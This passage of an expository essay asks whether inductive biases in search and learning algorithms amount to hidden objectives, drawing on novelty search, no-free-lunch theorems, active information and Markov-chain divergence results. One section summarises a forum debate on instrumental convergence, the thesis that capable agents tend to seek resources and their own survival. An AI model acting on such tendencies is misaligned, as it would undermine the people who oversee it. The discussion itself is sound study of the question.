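# Whether every inductive bias amounts to a hidden objective

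## Objectives, biases and three meanings of "hidden objective"

In computer science, a search is a procedure that produces candidates one after another and uses what it has found so far to choose what to try next and what to keep. Evolutionary algorithms search through designs by copying and mutating them, and training a neural network is a search through the possible settings of its parameters. Most searches have an *objective*, which is a function or ordering that ranks outcomes and that the search uses to choose what to keep or where to move. An example is the error that training reduces. Searches also have *inductive biases*, which are anything besides the data and the stated objective that makes some outcomes more likely than others, such as the starting point or the rule that turns one candidate into the next. For example, a mutation rule that lengthens a robot's legs more often than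 it shortens them will tend to fill a population with long-legged robots, even if nothing in the program scores leg length.

Whether such a tendency counts as an objective is part of a dispute about open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new and interesting results and has no final target. Advocates describe methods such as novelty search, which favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, as searches without objectives. Critics reply that the objective has only moved into the biases. Who is right depends largely on what "hidden objective" means, and on whether a bias responds to changes in the search as an objective would.

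The usual definition of inductive bias comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 described it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the observed examples. Gordon and desJardins, who quoted the definition in 1995, widened it to any factor, including consistency. Even Mitchell's version is broad. If a learner fits formulas to data, a penalty on long formulas in its score is a basis for choosing, and so is a random generator that happens to produce short formulas more often. Both count as bias in Mitchell's sense, although only the penalty ranks formulas. Because the penalty is part of the score the learner optimizes, some biases are objectives by definition. To avoid settling the question this way, "bias" can be used more narrowly, so that whatever the programmer wrote into the score belongs to the stated objective and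 "bias" covers the rest.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, formally separate the objective function from the search algorithm. An objective function *f* assigns a cost to every point in a finite space. A search algorithm *a* maps the points already visited, with their costs, to a new point. The definition does not require *a* to prefer low costs, so hill descending, hill climbing and random sampling all qualify, and any of them can run on any *f*.

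### Why a search needs a bias

The no-free-lunch theorem is about average performance over all objective functions. Let P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) be the probability that algorithm *a* meets the sequence of costs *d* in *m* evaluations of the function *f*. Wolpert and Macready proved that the sum of this probability over every possible *f* is the same for all algorithms. If hill descending beats random search at finding low points on some functions, its losses on other functions must cancel those gains. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a version for prediction that a reader can check by hand. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history,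 one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. A method can therefore do well only if it suits the problems it meets. Wolpert and Macready express this fit as an inner product between a vector for the algorithm and a vector of problem probabilities, and describe how "aligned" the two are.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that averaging uniformly over all possible histories is a strong assumption, because it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The only lesson they keep from the no-free-lunch theorem is that every learner working from data alone must have some bias. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that real problems share much structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit that structure. Both objections weaken the reading of the theorem on which all methods are equally good, but neither removes the need for a bias.

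But needing a bias is different from needing an objective. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. Each creature in an unlimited population computes a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to themselves. Every day brings one input, and a creature survives if its output equals the input. If the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11, the survivors include creatures that compute *x* and creatures that compute *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), reduced modulo 19, since the extra term is zero on all three days. If the fourth input is 0, the first kind answer 0 and live, while the second kind answer 9 and die. If the starting population was a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors do no better on day four than chance, 1 in 19. If simple functions were more common at the start, the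 survivors do better. The survival rule is the same in both cases and does not distinguish between the two kinds of creature during the first three days, so the improvement comes from the initial mix.

*The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to measure this sort of bias. For a target set of *k* outcomes in a space of *N*, the bias is the average probability that a query lands in the target, minus *k*/*N*, the probability under uniform sampling. A search with zero bias towards a target finds it no more often than chance would. The biases towards all targets of a given size add up to zero, so a bias towards some is a bias against others. The analyst chooses the target, so a positive bias towards it is not in itself evidence that the search has an aim. The same algorithm has a bias value for every possible target, and in all but the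 smallest spaces, a search that favours some outcomes will have a positive bias towards a great many targets.

### A search with two outcomes

A small example helps to distinguish a bias from an objective. Suppose a search can end in A or B, which both score 1, and its rule for proposing candidates picks A 90% of the time. On the measure of Montañez and colleagues, the bias towards A is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the bias towards B is −0.4. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the search prefers A, although both outcomes score the same.

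Now suppose B's score is raised to 1.01 and the search keeps the best of *n* independent proposals. It ends in B unless every proposal is A, so it finds B with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. A second search has no proposal bias, so it proposes A and B equally often, but its score includes a hidden bonus of 0.05 for A. A then scores 1.05 against B's 1.01, so the search ends in B only if A is never proposed, which has probability 0.5ⁿ.

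| Proposals drawn | Chance of ending in B: proposals favour A, no bonus | Chance of ending in B: even proposals, hidden bonus for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 99.5% | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |

Extra search weakens the effect of the proposal bias and makes the bonus more decisive. B overcomes the bonus only if its score lead exceeds 0.05, no matter how long the search runs. Under the proposal bias, B can win with any lead, even a millionth of a point, given enough proposals. Seven give it better than even odds, but if the rule offered A 99.9% of the time, even odds would take 693.

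Biologists have found a similar pattern in models of mutation bias, the tendency of some mutations to occur more often than others. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* describes simulations in which Cano and colleagues measured how strongly mutation bias influences the changes in proteins as they adapt. Their measure runs from 0 (no influence) to 1 (adaptive changes proportional to mutation rates). The influence was close to 1 when new mutations were scarce (population size times mutation rate of about 10⁻⁴). It fell to 0 when mutations were plentiful, with most of the drop occurring as that product rose from 10⁻² to 1. Scarce mutations are like a search with *n* = 1, because the first variant to appear tends to spread. When mutations are plentiful, better variants also appear and selection can favor them.

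The contrast does not always hold. If the proposal rule never offers B, the chance of finding B is zero at every *n*, and no run of the search, however long, can distinguish that rule from an infinitely large bonus for A. Very rare outcomes are nearly as difficult in practice. If B makes up one proposal in a billion, the search needs almost 700 million proposals for an even chance of finding it. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, studied populations in which genetic sequences map very unevenly onto the traits that selection acts on, so that most sequences produce one of a small minority of traits. Common traits could arise and take over the population even where rarer and fitter ones were within reach. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* reports a related result from Dingle and colleagues, who sampled RNA sequences of length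 126 uniformly, with no selection. The molecules' shapes closely matched a database of natural non-coding RNAs in properties such as the number of stems. An observer who attributed those features of natural RNA to selection might well be mistaking the effect of a bias for that of an objective.

A bias can also last forever when the objective scores several outcomes equally. If B's score is set back to 1 and the search keeps the first of several equally good candidates, it will end in A 90% of the time, whether it makes one proposal or a million, because A and B score the same. Similarly, when large neural networks are trained, many parameter settings often fit the training data perfectly. The algorithm's tendency towards some of them, which researchers call implicit regularisation, need not fade however long training runs, and in some cases the setting it reaches minimises a specific function.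 So a tendency that disappears with more search is probably not an objective, but one that persists could be an objective or only a bias.

### Three claims under one name

People who call a bias a hidden objective may mean any of three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence. The names used below for these meanings are not standard terms.

The weakest is the *redescription claim*, that some function exists whose optimisation reproduces what the search did. One can always confirm it after the fact by writing such a function down. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, any history of behaviour fits a utility function that rates that history above all others. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that for any behaviour and any reward function,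 some planning procedure leads from the reward to the behaviour. Even a reward of zero everywhere works if the planner ignores its input. Preferring simple explanations does not rule out such degenerate pairs of planner and reward, because they are among the simplest that fit. Learning can be redescribed in a similar way. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any probability distribution can be treated as a preference for simplicity, since one can always choose a code that gives the most likely outcomes the shortest descriptions. It is hard to see what observation could refute the redescription claim, so knowing that it is true reveals very little about any particular search.

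The *stable-objective claim* is that one function, fixed in advance, predicts the outcome across different data and tasks. A researcher can confirm it by writing the function down first, then varying the data, the scores or the amount of search and checking whether the predictions hold. The claim fails if the function has to be rewritten for each new case, or if someone proves that no single function could cover all the cases.

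The search with a hidden bonus passes, because adding 0.05 to A's score predicts its results for any number of proposals and any lead B has. The search with lopsided proposals fails, at least for functions that add a fixed bonus. When B scores 1.01, this search usually ends in A if it draws six or fewer proposals and in B if it draws seven or more. A search with even proposals and a fixed bonus for A can't reproduce this pattern. A bonus above 0.01 wrongly makes A the likely result at fifty proposals, and a bonus below 0.01 wrongly makes B the likely result at five. The bonus could shrink as the number of proposals grows, but then the function would no longer rank outcomes, and the claim would again be only a redescription.

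Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) score such comparisons in *Agents and Devices*, using two descriptions of an object moving in a grid world with four coloured balloons. The "device" description is a table that gives the next move from the last move and whatever lies in front. The "agent" description names a balloon as the goal and assumes that most moves are optimal for reaching it. Each description assigns a probability to the object's path, and Bayes' rule uses these probabilities to compare the two. For an object that went straight to the magenta balloon, the negative log probability, where lower is better, was 11.3 for the agent description and 18.2 for the device. For an object that turned whenever it met a wall, the agent description scored 45.6 and the device 20.1. A rule for turning right at walls accounts for this second object's path without any goal, though they remark that one might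 want to say it "wants to avoid walls". The scores do not quite settle whether it had that goal, because the only goals tested were the four balloons. The test ruled out only the hypothesis that the object was heading for a balloon. Any verdict that a system has no stable objective likewise depends on which functions the investigator tried.

The *pursuit claim* is the strongest of the three. It says that the system changes course to keep reaching the favoured outcome when circumstances change. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) provide a test for this in *Discovering Agents*, where they define an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A mouse that has learned that the cheese is usually on the right passes, because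 it will go left if the cheese moves and the mouse learns of it. A thermostat fails, because it would behave the same way if the heater were altered to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the altered heater. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. The training process adapts when the effects of actions change, but the frozen policy it produces generally does not.

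In the two-outcome search, the equivalent experiment is to reverse the proposal rule so that it offers B nine times in ten. A search that tended towards A only because of its proposals will now end mostly in B. The search with the bonus will still end in A, provided it draws enough proposals and B's lead stays under 0.05. A system can also meet the stable-objective claim and fail this test. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play at a high level without looking ahead, and Orseau and colleagues point out that "it wants to win at the game of go" describes the network far more briefly than a list of its weights would. If the rules of Go changed, the frozen network would still choose moves for the old game.

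A system that fails a pursuit test may lack the ability rather than the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem for agents built on language models. The agent it tested was sensitive to task difficulty and to irrelevant cues that resembled goals, but robust to changes that left the difficulty alone, which are the changes a fair test should use. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents even in principle, since a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. That argument considers only outward behaviour, whereas someone studying a search program can usually read the code, change the proposal rule while leaving the score alone, and run the search again.

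## The dispute over whether open-ended search hides an objective

The dispute centres on a short program called novelty search. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate it with a simulated robot that must cross a maze under the control of a small neural network. An ordinary evolutionary search would score each network by how close its robot ends up to the exit. If a dead end lies near the exit, robots collect there, because backing out worsens their score. Novelty search leaves the exit out of the score and favours robots that end up where few others have. On a hard maze, it found the exit far more often than the distance-based search did.

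### How novelty search works

After each run, the program reduces what the robot did to a short description. In the maze, the description is the pair of coordinates where the robot stopped, so two robots that reach the same corner by different routes count as identical. For a two-legged walking robot, Lehman and Stanley recorded the position of its centre of mass once a second. The set of all possible descriptions is the behaviour space.

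The program then measures how crowded the new robot's part of that space is. It looks for the *k* nearest descriptions among the current population and an archive of earlier robots, and averages the distances to them:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)]

Here *x* is the new description, μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours, and ρ is the novelty score. Lehman and Stanley set *k* to 15. A robot whose score passes a threshold enters the archive permanently, which makes the search less likely to return to earlier behaviours after the population has moved on. The networks with the highest scores reproduce, with mutations, and the cycle repeats.

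For example, suppose *k* is 3 and four earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (3, 4), (6, 5) and (6, 12). Robot P stops at (6, 8). Its distances from the four are 10, 5, 3 and 4, so its novelty score is (3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4. Robot Q stops at (3, 1), and its three nearest neighbours are 3, 3.16 and 5 away, so it scores 3.72 and ranks below P. Two more robots then stop at (6, 7) and (7, 8), each one unit from P's spot. After that, a robot that stopped at (6, 8) would score only (1 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1.67, while one that stopped at Q's spot would still score 3.72. The ranking has reversed, although none of these calculations used the position of the exit.

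### Whether novelty is itself an objective

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) list four common objections to their method, one of which is that novelty search seems to have an objective because it scores every candidate and breeds from the highest scorers. They answer that objectives in evolutionary computation have traditionally described areas of the search space towards which evolution should go, whereas novelty favours no particular area. Novelty also depends on what the search has already found, keeps changing, and has little to do with the problem the experimenter wants to solve. They expect people to go on arguing about the word "objective", but think that using it for both kinds of incentive hides a real difference.

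Lehman and Stanley do not always keep to the distinction themselves. They write that novelty search "explicitly maximizes novelty" when arguing that it is not a random walk. They describe it as search with "no objective other than continually finding novel behaviors", and report that their algorithm solves the hard maze almost every time "when finding novel behavior is the objective". They also suggest combining novelty and fitness as separate objectives in a multi-objective search, which only makes sense if an optimiser can maximise novelty.

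These statements are consistent if "objective" has two meanings, which the editorial *To know the objective is not (necessarily) to know the objective function* (2018) separates. The objective is the goal, such as reaching the exit, and the objective function is whatever the search maximises or minimises. The editorial criticises novelty search for having no incentive to find the best solution efficiently, or at all, which is almost the reverse of the usual complaint. In these terms, novelty search has an objective function but no objective. If an objective is instead any ordering that a search uses to decide what to keep, the novelty score is an objective, but not a hidden one, since Lehman and Stanley publish its formula.

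Their reply works better against the stable-objective claim. In the example above, the search ranked P's stopping place above Q's and later reversed the ranking. No fixed function of stopping places alone can produce both rankings, but a function that also takes the list of earlier stopping places as an input can, and the novelty score is such a function. So the search has no stable objective if an outcome is a single stopping place, but it might have one if an outcome is the whole record of where the search has been. Some researchers do define objectives over how often a search visits each place. Novelty search also passes a mild version of the pursuit test, since selection shifts elsewhere when robots crowd into one area. But it keeps pursuing novelty, which is the aim its designers announced.

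The reply's first two claims, that novelty is relative and that it keeps changing, do not distinguish novelty from ordinary fitness. In coevolution, candidates earn their scores against one another, so a chess program's score falls when its rivals improve. Lehman and Stanley treat coevolution as a form of fitness-based search and describe novelty as "driven by a coevolutionary dynamic". The reply therefore depends largely on its remaining claim, that novelty favours no region.

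That is roughly right in an enclosed maze but not in an open space, where the average distance to any finite set of earlier robots grows without limit as a stopping place moves away from them in any direction. The score therefore rewards going outwards. If the maze has a gap in its outer wall, a spot far enough outside will outscore every spot inside, however much of the inside is still unexplored. Lehman and Stanley tested a maze of this kind because they suspected that robots could score as novel by wandering off in slightly different directions without learning anything about the maze.

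### What else decides where the search goes

Even where the score is neutral between regions, other parts of the program, such as the way it makes new networks, affect which regions the search reaches. Lehman and Stanley used NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and occasionally adds to them. In the maze experiment, the probability of adding a connection was 0.1 and that of adding a node was 0.005. Small networks therefore come first, and the simple behaviours they can produce tend to come first too. Lehman and Stanley regard this as an advantage, and write that the search runs from low to high complexity, whereas a fitness-based search runs from low to high fitness. A fitness-based search produces its ordering by comparing candidates and keeping the fitter ones. In novelty search, the drift from simple to complex is a bias in what the program proposes, because nothing in the search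 compares two networks and keeps the simpler one.

The walls of the maze have an even stronger effect, since they make some stopping places impossible. Lehman and Stanley rely on such limits when they argue that novelty search does not wander forever, because most tasks allow only so many kinds of behaviour. A walking robot, for example, can move only as physics and its body permit. As with the proposal rule that never offered B, one can tell a wall from an infinite penalty by looking at a map of the maze, but not from the results alone.

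The experiment uses the exit's location in two ways. First, the program checks whether each robot has reached the exit. This determines when the run ends and which robot the experimenter keeps, but not which robots reproduce. Second, each robot has four sensors that act as a compass pointing to the exit. The sensors make some paths easier to evolve but don't rank them, because a network can use the sensors to steer towards the exit or away from it, and selection favours either habit only if it leads somewhere new.

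The behaviour description is harder to classify because the program needs it to compute the score, and changing it can change the ranking, but it does not rank anything by itself. Suppose the program recorded only the first coordinate of each stopping place in the earlier example. Compared with the original four robots, P would then score (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1 and Q would score (0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2, so Q would rank higher from the start. The formula for distance can also change the ranking. If one candidate has neighbours at distances 5, 5 and 5, and another has them at 1, 1 and 12, the first has the higher average distance, 5 against 4.67, but the second has the higher average squared distance, 48.7 against 25. Lehman and Stanley used plain distances for the mazes in their chapter and squared distances in their journal article.

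They acknowledge that the choice of measure "biases the search in a fundamentally different way than the fitness function". They say they recorded where the robot stops because reaching the goal matters in a maze and the manner of moving does not. So the designers' knowledge of the task shaped the score, even though the score did not use the exit's coordinates. One variant did use them, because it described each robot only by its fitness, which depends on its distance from the exit. All robots on a circle around the exit then counted as the same. Even so, being closer to the exit did not in itself raise a robot's score. A robot at the exit was novel only as long as few others had come equally close.

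Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) criticise this part of the method in *Agent Spaces*. They argue that what novelty search explores, how diverse its results are and how much reward it ends up with all depend on the beliefs of whoever wrote the description. If every problem needs its own hand-made description, it is hard to separate the merits of the algorithm from those of its user. They propose instead recording what an agent does in a chosen set of situations, which doesn't require knowing what matters in the task. They concede that choosing the situations and their weights is still somewhat subjective. However, they classify novelty search with methods that explore using some structure other than expected reward, and do not claim that reward is its hidden objective.

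The critics are making two different charges. The first, that novelty is itself an objective, concerns the score and is correct if any ranking used for selection counts as an objective. The second, that the designer's preferences enter through the description of the robots' behavior, is also correct, at least for the maze. But together they don't show that the search ranks robots by what its designer wanted. A description chosen with the exit in mind makes it easy to distinguish the places where robots stop, but the score doesn't favor the exit over other stopping places.

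Picbreeder is a website where people evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like and building on one another's results. Lehman and Stanley offer it as another example of search without an objective, because only its users' varied tastes drive it. Each choice ranks the pictures on offer, so every user has an objective, though perhaps a different one each day. But the site has no single ranking that covers all the choices. It would come much closer to having one if the users shared a strong taste, or if a single AI model judged every picture.

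### Novelty-seeking and expected utility

A thread on the discussion site LessWrong raised the same issue for agents in general. Its standard was the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, Vendrov suggested that if Lehman and Stanley are right, coherent agents with stable goals will reliably lose to incoherent searches that pursue novelty. That would count against instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

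Another commenter answered that pursuing novelty is not incoherent. An agent with an ordinary goal often has reason to look for new things, because what it learns will help it reach the goal. On this view, the searches that Lehman and Stanley compared could not plan, so a search with a fixed goal had no way to seek novelty as a means to it. And if incoherent searches did work better, a coherent agent could harness one. The rejoinder was that this last step assumes too much. If incoherent searches are superior, coherent agents may not last long enough to use them, and evolution has so far produced organisms, including humans, that are easily led into a set of bets that is certain to lose.

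The commenter is right on the narrow question of compatibility, as the example of the two robots shows. Preferring P's spot to Q's and later Q's to P's looks inconsistent only if the outcomes are spots. An agent whose utility is the number of different spots visited so far can have consistent preferences throughout. However, this supports only the redescription claim. The reply in the thread made a similar point, that the Bayesian formalism has enough free parameters to redescribe nearly any successful algorithm after the fact.

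Novelty search as Lehman and Stanley run it is not an agent of that kind in any case. An agent that wanted as much novelty as possible over a whole run would keep an unremarkable robot if it expected the robot's descendants to reach new places. Novelty search is likely to discard that robot, because it scores each one only against what the search has already found. Lehman and Stanley point out that the behaviour space "cannot be explored purposefully", since no one knows in advance how to get to its empty parts. The commenter on LessWrong distinguished optimisation by search, as in genetic algorithms and natural selection, from optimisation by agents, such as brains and control systems. Novelty search is optimisation by search, so its performance is weak evidence about whether agents that plan will have stable goals.

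A later commenter in the thread separated two questions that Vendrov's post had combined, whether capable entities commonly resist attacks and want resources, and whether they come to maximise one utility function. They may do the former without ever doing the latter. Similarly, a search can have several strong biases without a single ordering behind them.

### Counting every gain as information about a target

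Another argument for hidden objectives comes from the no-free-lunch theorem. If no search beats random sampling on average over all problems, then it seems that a search that beats it on a particular problem must contain information about that problem. Dembski and Marks (2009) propose a way to measure this information in *Conservation of Information in Search*. Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that the complexity of living things requires a designer, and most of the replies come from opponents of that view.

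Let *p* be the probability that uniformly random guessing hits the target, and *q* the probability that the search under study does. Dembski and Marks call −log₂ *p* the endogenous information, which measures how hard the problem is for blind guessing, and −log₂ *q* the exogenous information, which measures how hard it still is for the search. The difference is the *active information*, log₂(*q*/*p*). Their example is a lock with 100,000 combinations, set by five wheels numbered 0 to 9. Eight different guesses open it with probability 0.00008, so the endogenous information is 13.6 bits. Someone who knows that all five digits are even has only 3,125 combinations to try. Eight guesses then succeed with probability 0.00256, so the exogenous information is 8.6 bits and the active information is 5 bits.

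The measure fits its name here, as it does for Richard Dawkins's "Weasel" program, which turns random letters into a line from *Hamlet* by keeping the strings that match it best. According to *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009), random typing would take about 10⁴⁰ tries to find the line and one version of the program takes about 728, a difference of roughly 124 bits. The program scores strings against the line itself, so in this case the gain does come from an objective.

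Dembski and Marks use "active information" for both the knowledge built into a search and the number log₂(*q*/*p*), and treat the two as equivalent, but one of their own examples shows that they are not. If the target is rare, *Q* random guesses are about *Q* times as likely to find it as one guess, which gives log₂ *Q* bits of active information. So 1,024 random guesses give 10 bits, twice as much as knowing that every digit on the lock is even, although the guesser knows nothing about the target. This particular problem does not arise if the searches being compared make the same number of guesses, as in the lock example.

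The baseline is harder to fix. Dembski and Marks assume a uniform distribution, on the old principle that possibilities should be given equal probability when nothing is known about them. But the principle doesn't specify which possibilities to treat as equally likely. Suppose a robot stops somewhere in a circular arena with a radius of 10 metres, and the target is a circle with a radius of 1 metre at the centre. If equal areas of floor are equally likely, a robot stopping at random hits the target 1% of the time. If all distances from the centre are equally likely, it does so 10% of the time. A search that succeeds 10% of the time therefore has 3.3 bits of active information on the first baseline and none on the second, though the search is the same.

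The no-free-lunch theorem also depends on a uniform distribution, in this case over problems. Häggström (2005) pointed this out in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, a reply to an earlier book by Dembski. Picking a function uniformly from all possible functions is the same as picking its value at each point independently, just as picking uniformly from the 36 results of two fair dice is the same as rolling each die separately. On a landscape made this way, the height of one point gives no information about the heights of its neighbours, so climbing uphill is no better than guessing. Häggström considers the theorem correct but banal, and almost irrelevant to biology. If neighbouring points tend to have similar heights, as they do in most problems that people care about, a hill climber can beat random guessing without knowing where the top is.

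Such a hill climber has positive active information, and Dembski and Marks would call it problem-specific information that someone put into the search. They count knowledge of the space's structure as well as of the target's location, so smoothness qualifies. But a search can benefit from a smooth landscape whether or not anyone chose the landscape for that reason. In *Fitness surfaces and searches*, Felsenstein and English (2015) criticized a later version of the argument by Dembski, Winston Ewert and Marks. *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) explains that the critics accept the theorems but dispute what follows from them. In the critics' simple model, organisms that reproduce and differ in fitness find fitter forms much more effectively than random guessing would. Calling that advantage "information" does not show that a designer had to supply it.

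Dembski and Marks also recommend, independently of these arguments, that researchers who report an impressive evolutionary search say how hard the problem is for blind guessing and how much the programmer's knowledge contributed. This is reasonable advice, and for novelty search it would mean accounting for the behaviour description, the compass and the walls. But we can't tell from a single number of bits which of these made the search succeed, or whether any of them was an objective.

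### A bias towards a target without an aim

The measure of bias that Montañez and colleagues use also takes uniform sampling as its baseline, but it makes it easier to see how a search can beat that baseline on a target without having the target as its objective. Take a four-sided die, loaded so that its faces come up with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Uniform sampling would give each face 0.25, so the die's bias is +0.45 towards the first face and −0.15 towards each of the others, which adds up to zero. For targets of two faces, the bias is +0.3 for the three pairs that include the first face and −0.3 for the three that don't. Counting every target of one, two or three faces, the die is biased towards seven and against seven. The loading helps someone who bets on the first face and hurts someone who bets on the second, but the die has no objective. In Dembski and Marks's terms, it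 has 1.5 bits of active information about the first face and −1.3 bits about each of the others.

Montañez and colleagues also prove that strong biases are rare. If *p* is the target's share of the space, the proportion of targets of that size with a bias of at least *b* cannot exceed *p*/(*p* + *b*). For single faces of the die and a bias of 0.45, the limit is 0.25/0.70, or about 36%, so at most one of the four faces can have a bias that strong. A search that is very good at finding one small target must therefore be bad at finding most others of the same size. This constrains any designer who wants a search that is good at everything, but it doesn't show where the bias came from.

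Their introductory example is a shopper who wants good bananas and avoids any that look underripe or overripe, and so does better than by picking at random. Suppose a second shopper ignores ripeness and takes whatever is on the nearest shelf, where the staff happen to have put the best fruit. If both come home with the same proportion of good bananas, both have the same bias towards them. Rearranging the shelves would tell the shoppers apart, because the first would walk to wherever the good fruit had gone, while the second would come home with worse bananas.

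The equivalent for novelty search is to move the exit to a corner that few robots reach, after removing their compasses so that they get no signal from the exit. The search's bias towards the exit may well become negative, but selection will favour the same robots as before until one of them meets the stopping test. A search scored on distance to the exit would start favouring different robots in the first generation.

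## Describing any search as optimisation

Critics of novelty search could argue on mathematical grounds that every search must be optimising something. A theorem from information theory comes close to supporting this. It covers any random search whose rules stay fixed and whose next candidate depends only on the present one (a Markov chain). If such a search has a long-run distribution, meaning a share of its time that it ends up spending on each outcome, then its probabilities never move further away from those shares. But that distance is a property of the probabilities, and it need not rank the outcomes.

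### A quantity that never rises

The theorem measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the search is at outcome *x* at some step, and π(*x*) is the long-run share of *x*, the divergence is

D(*p* ‖ π) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln [*p*(*x*)/π(*x*)]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Cover proves in *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?* that it never grows between two runs of the same Markov chain with finitely many states. The proof starts the runs from different distributions and compares their joint probabilities of the present and next states. The divergence between these joint probabilities equals the divergence at the present step, because both runs choose their next state by the same rules. It also equals the divergence at the next step plus a term that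 cannot be negative, so the divergence at the next step is no larger than at the present one. A run that starts at the equilibrium distribution π stays there, so the other run's divergence from π never grows. Murray and Salakhutdinov (2008) show in *Notes on the KL-divergence between a Markov chain and its equilibrium distribution* that this remains true with the two distributions swapped.

Cover adds that the divergence falls to zero if the long-run distribution is unique. This also requires that the search not cycle with a fixed period. For example, a search that switches between A and B at every step spends half its time on each, but if it starts at A, its divergence from an even split stays at ln 2, or about 0.69, forever.

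Similar theorems exist for populations under natural selection and for chemical reactions, and *Relative entropy in biological systems* (2015) reviews the conditions each one needs. The result is therefore fairly general. It also gives the redescription claim more substance than a utility function made up after the search would, because anyone who knows its rules can calculate π before running it.

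It gives much less support to the stable-objective claim. Take a search that proposes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and accepts every proposal. If it starts at B, its divergence from the long-run shares is ln 10, or about 2.3, and one step brings this to zero. The search can be described as minimising its distance from a 90–10 split, but that split is just the proposal probabilities. If the programmer changes them to 60% and 40%, the "objective" changes too, and nobody could have predicted the new one from the old.

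### A loop that no ranking explains

The theorem also leaves open whether a search has any order of preference among its outcomes. Suppose a search moves between three outcomes, A, B and C, arranged in a circle. At each step it goes clockwise (A to B, B to C, C to A) with probability 0.6, goes anticlockwise with probability 0.2, and stays put otherwise. In the long run it spends a third of its time at each outcome. If it starts at A, its probability of being at each outcome changes as follows:

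| Step | A | B | C | Divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.099 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.376 | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.004 |

The divergence drops at every step, as the theorem requires, while the most likely position goes from A to B to C and back to A. For each typical step to count as an improvement, B would have to rank above A, C above B, and A above C, which is impossible in any ranking. Ranking all three equally is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the search goes clockwise.

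A critic could reply that the search's objective is to move clockwise. This works if the function counts laps as well as positions, because the net number of clockwise moves rises by 0.4 per step on average. However, such a function ranks histories rather than outcomes, a difficulty that also arose with novelty search.

Physicists and probabilists have a condition that rules out circulation of this kind, called *detailed balance*. It requires that, in the long run, the search moves from *x* to *y* as often as from *y* to *x*:

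π(*x*) × P(*x* → *y*) = π(*y*) × P(*y* → *x*)

The loop violates the condition. Over a thousand steps, it goes from A to B about 200 times and from B to A about 67 times. If both probabilities were 0.4, detailed balance would hold and the long-run shares would still be a third each. The two searches therefore have the same "objective" according to the KL theorem, although only the loop circulates.

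When detailed balance holds, outcomes can always be ranked by their long-run shares. A step from a rarer outcome to a more common one is more probable than the reverse step, in proportion to their shares. This shows that a ranking would fit the search's movements, but not that the search uses one as a hidden objective. For example, the search that accepts A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time satisfies detailed balance, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, but nothing in it compares A with B.

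A process can also lower a quantity without being driven by it. A path that spirals down a hill loses height all the way without following the steepest slope. Following the steepest slope is called gradient flow, and which direction is steepest depends on how distance is measured. *Characterisation of gradient flows on finite state Markov chains* (Dietert, 2014) and an earlier construction by Jan Maas together show that the probabilities of a continuous-time chain follow the steepest descent of the KL divergence, for some measure of distance, if and only if detailed balance holds.

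Dietert then allowed any smooth function of the probabilities in place of the divergence. For the chain to be a gradient flow, the matrix of its transition rates must still have real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors. This excludes chains that oscillate. A continuous-time version of the three-outcome loop, with rates of 0.6 and 0.2, fails because its nonzero eigenvalues are −1.2 ± 0.35*i*. Its divergence falls throughout, yet it is not a gradient flow of any smooth function of its probabilities.

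Even when a chain passes, the function it descends is not unique. For chains with detailed balance, Dietert gives a quadratic function that, with a different measure of distance, produces the same movement as the KL divergence. So even if a search descends some function, one generally can't tell which function from the movement alone.

### Neural network training that circulates

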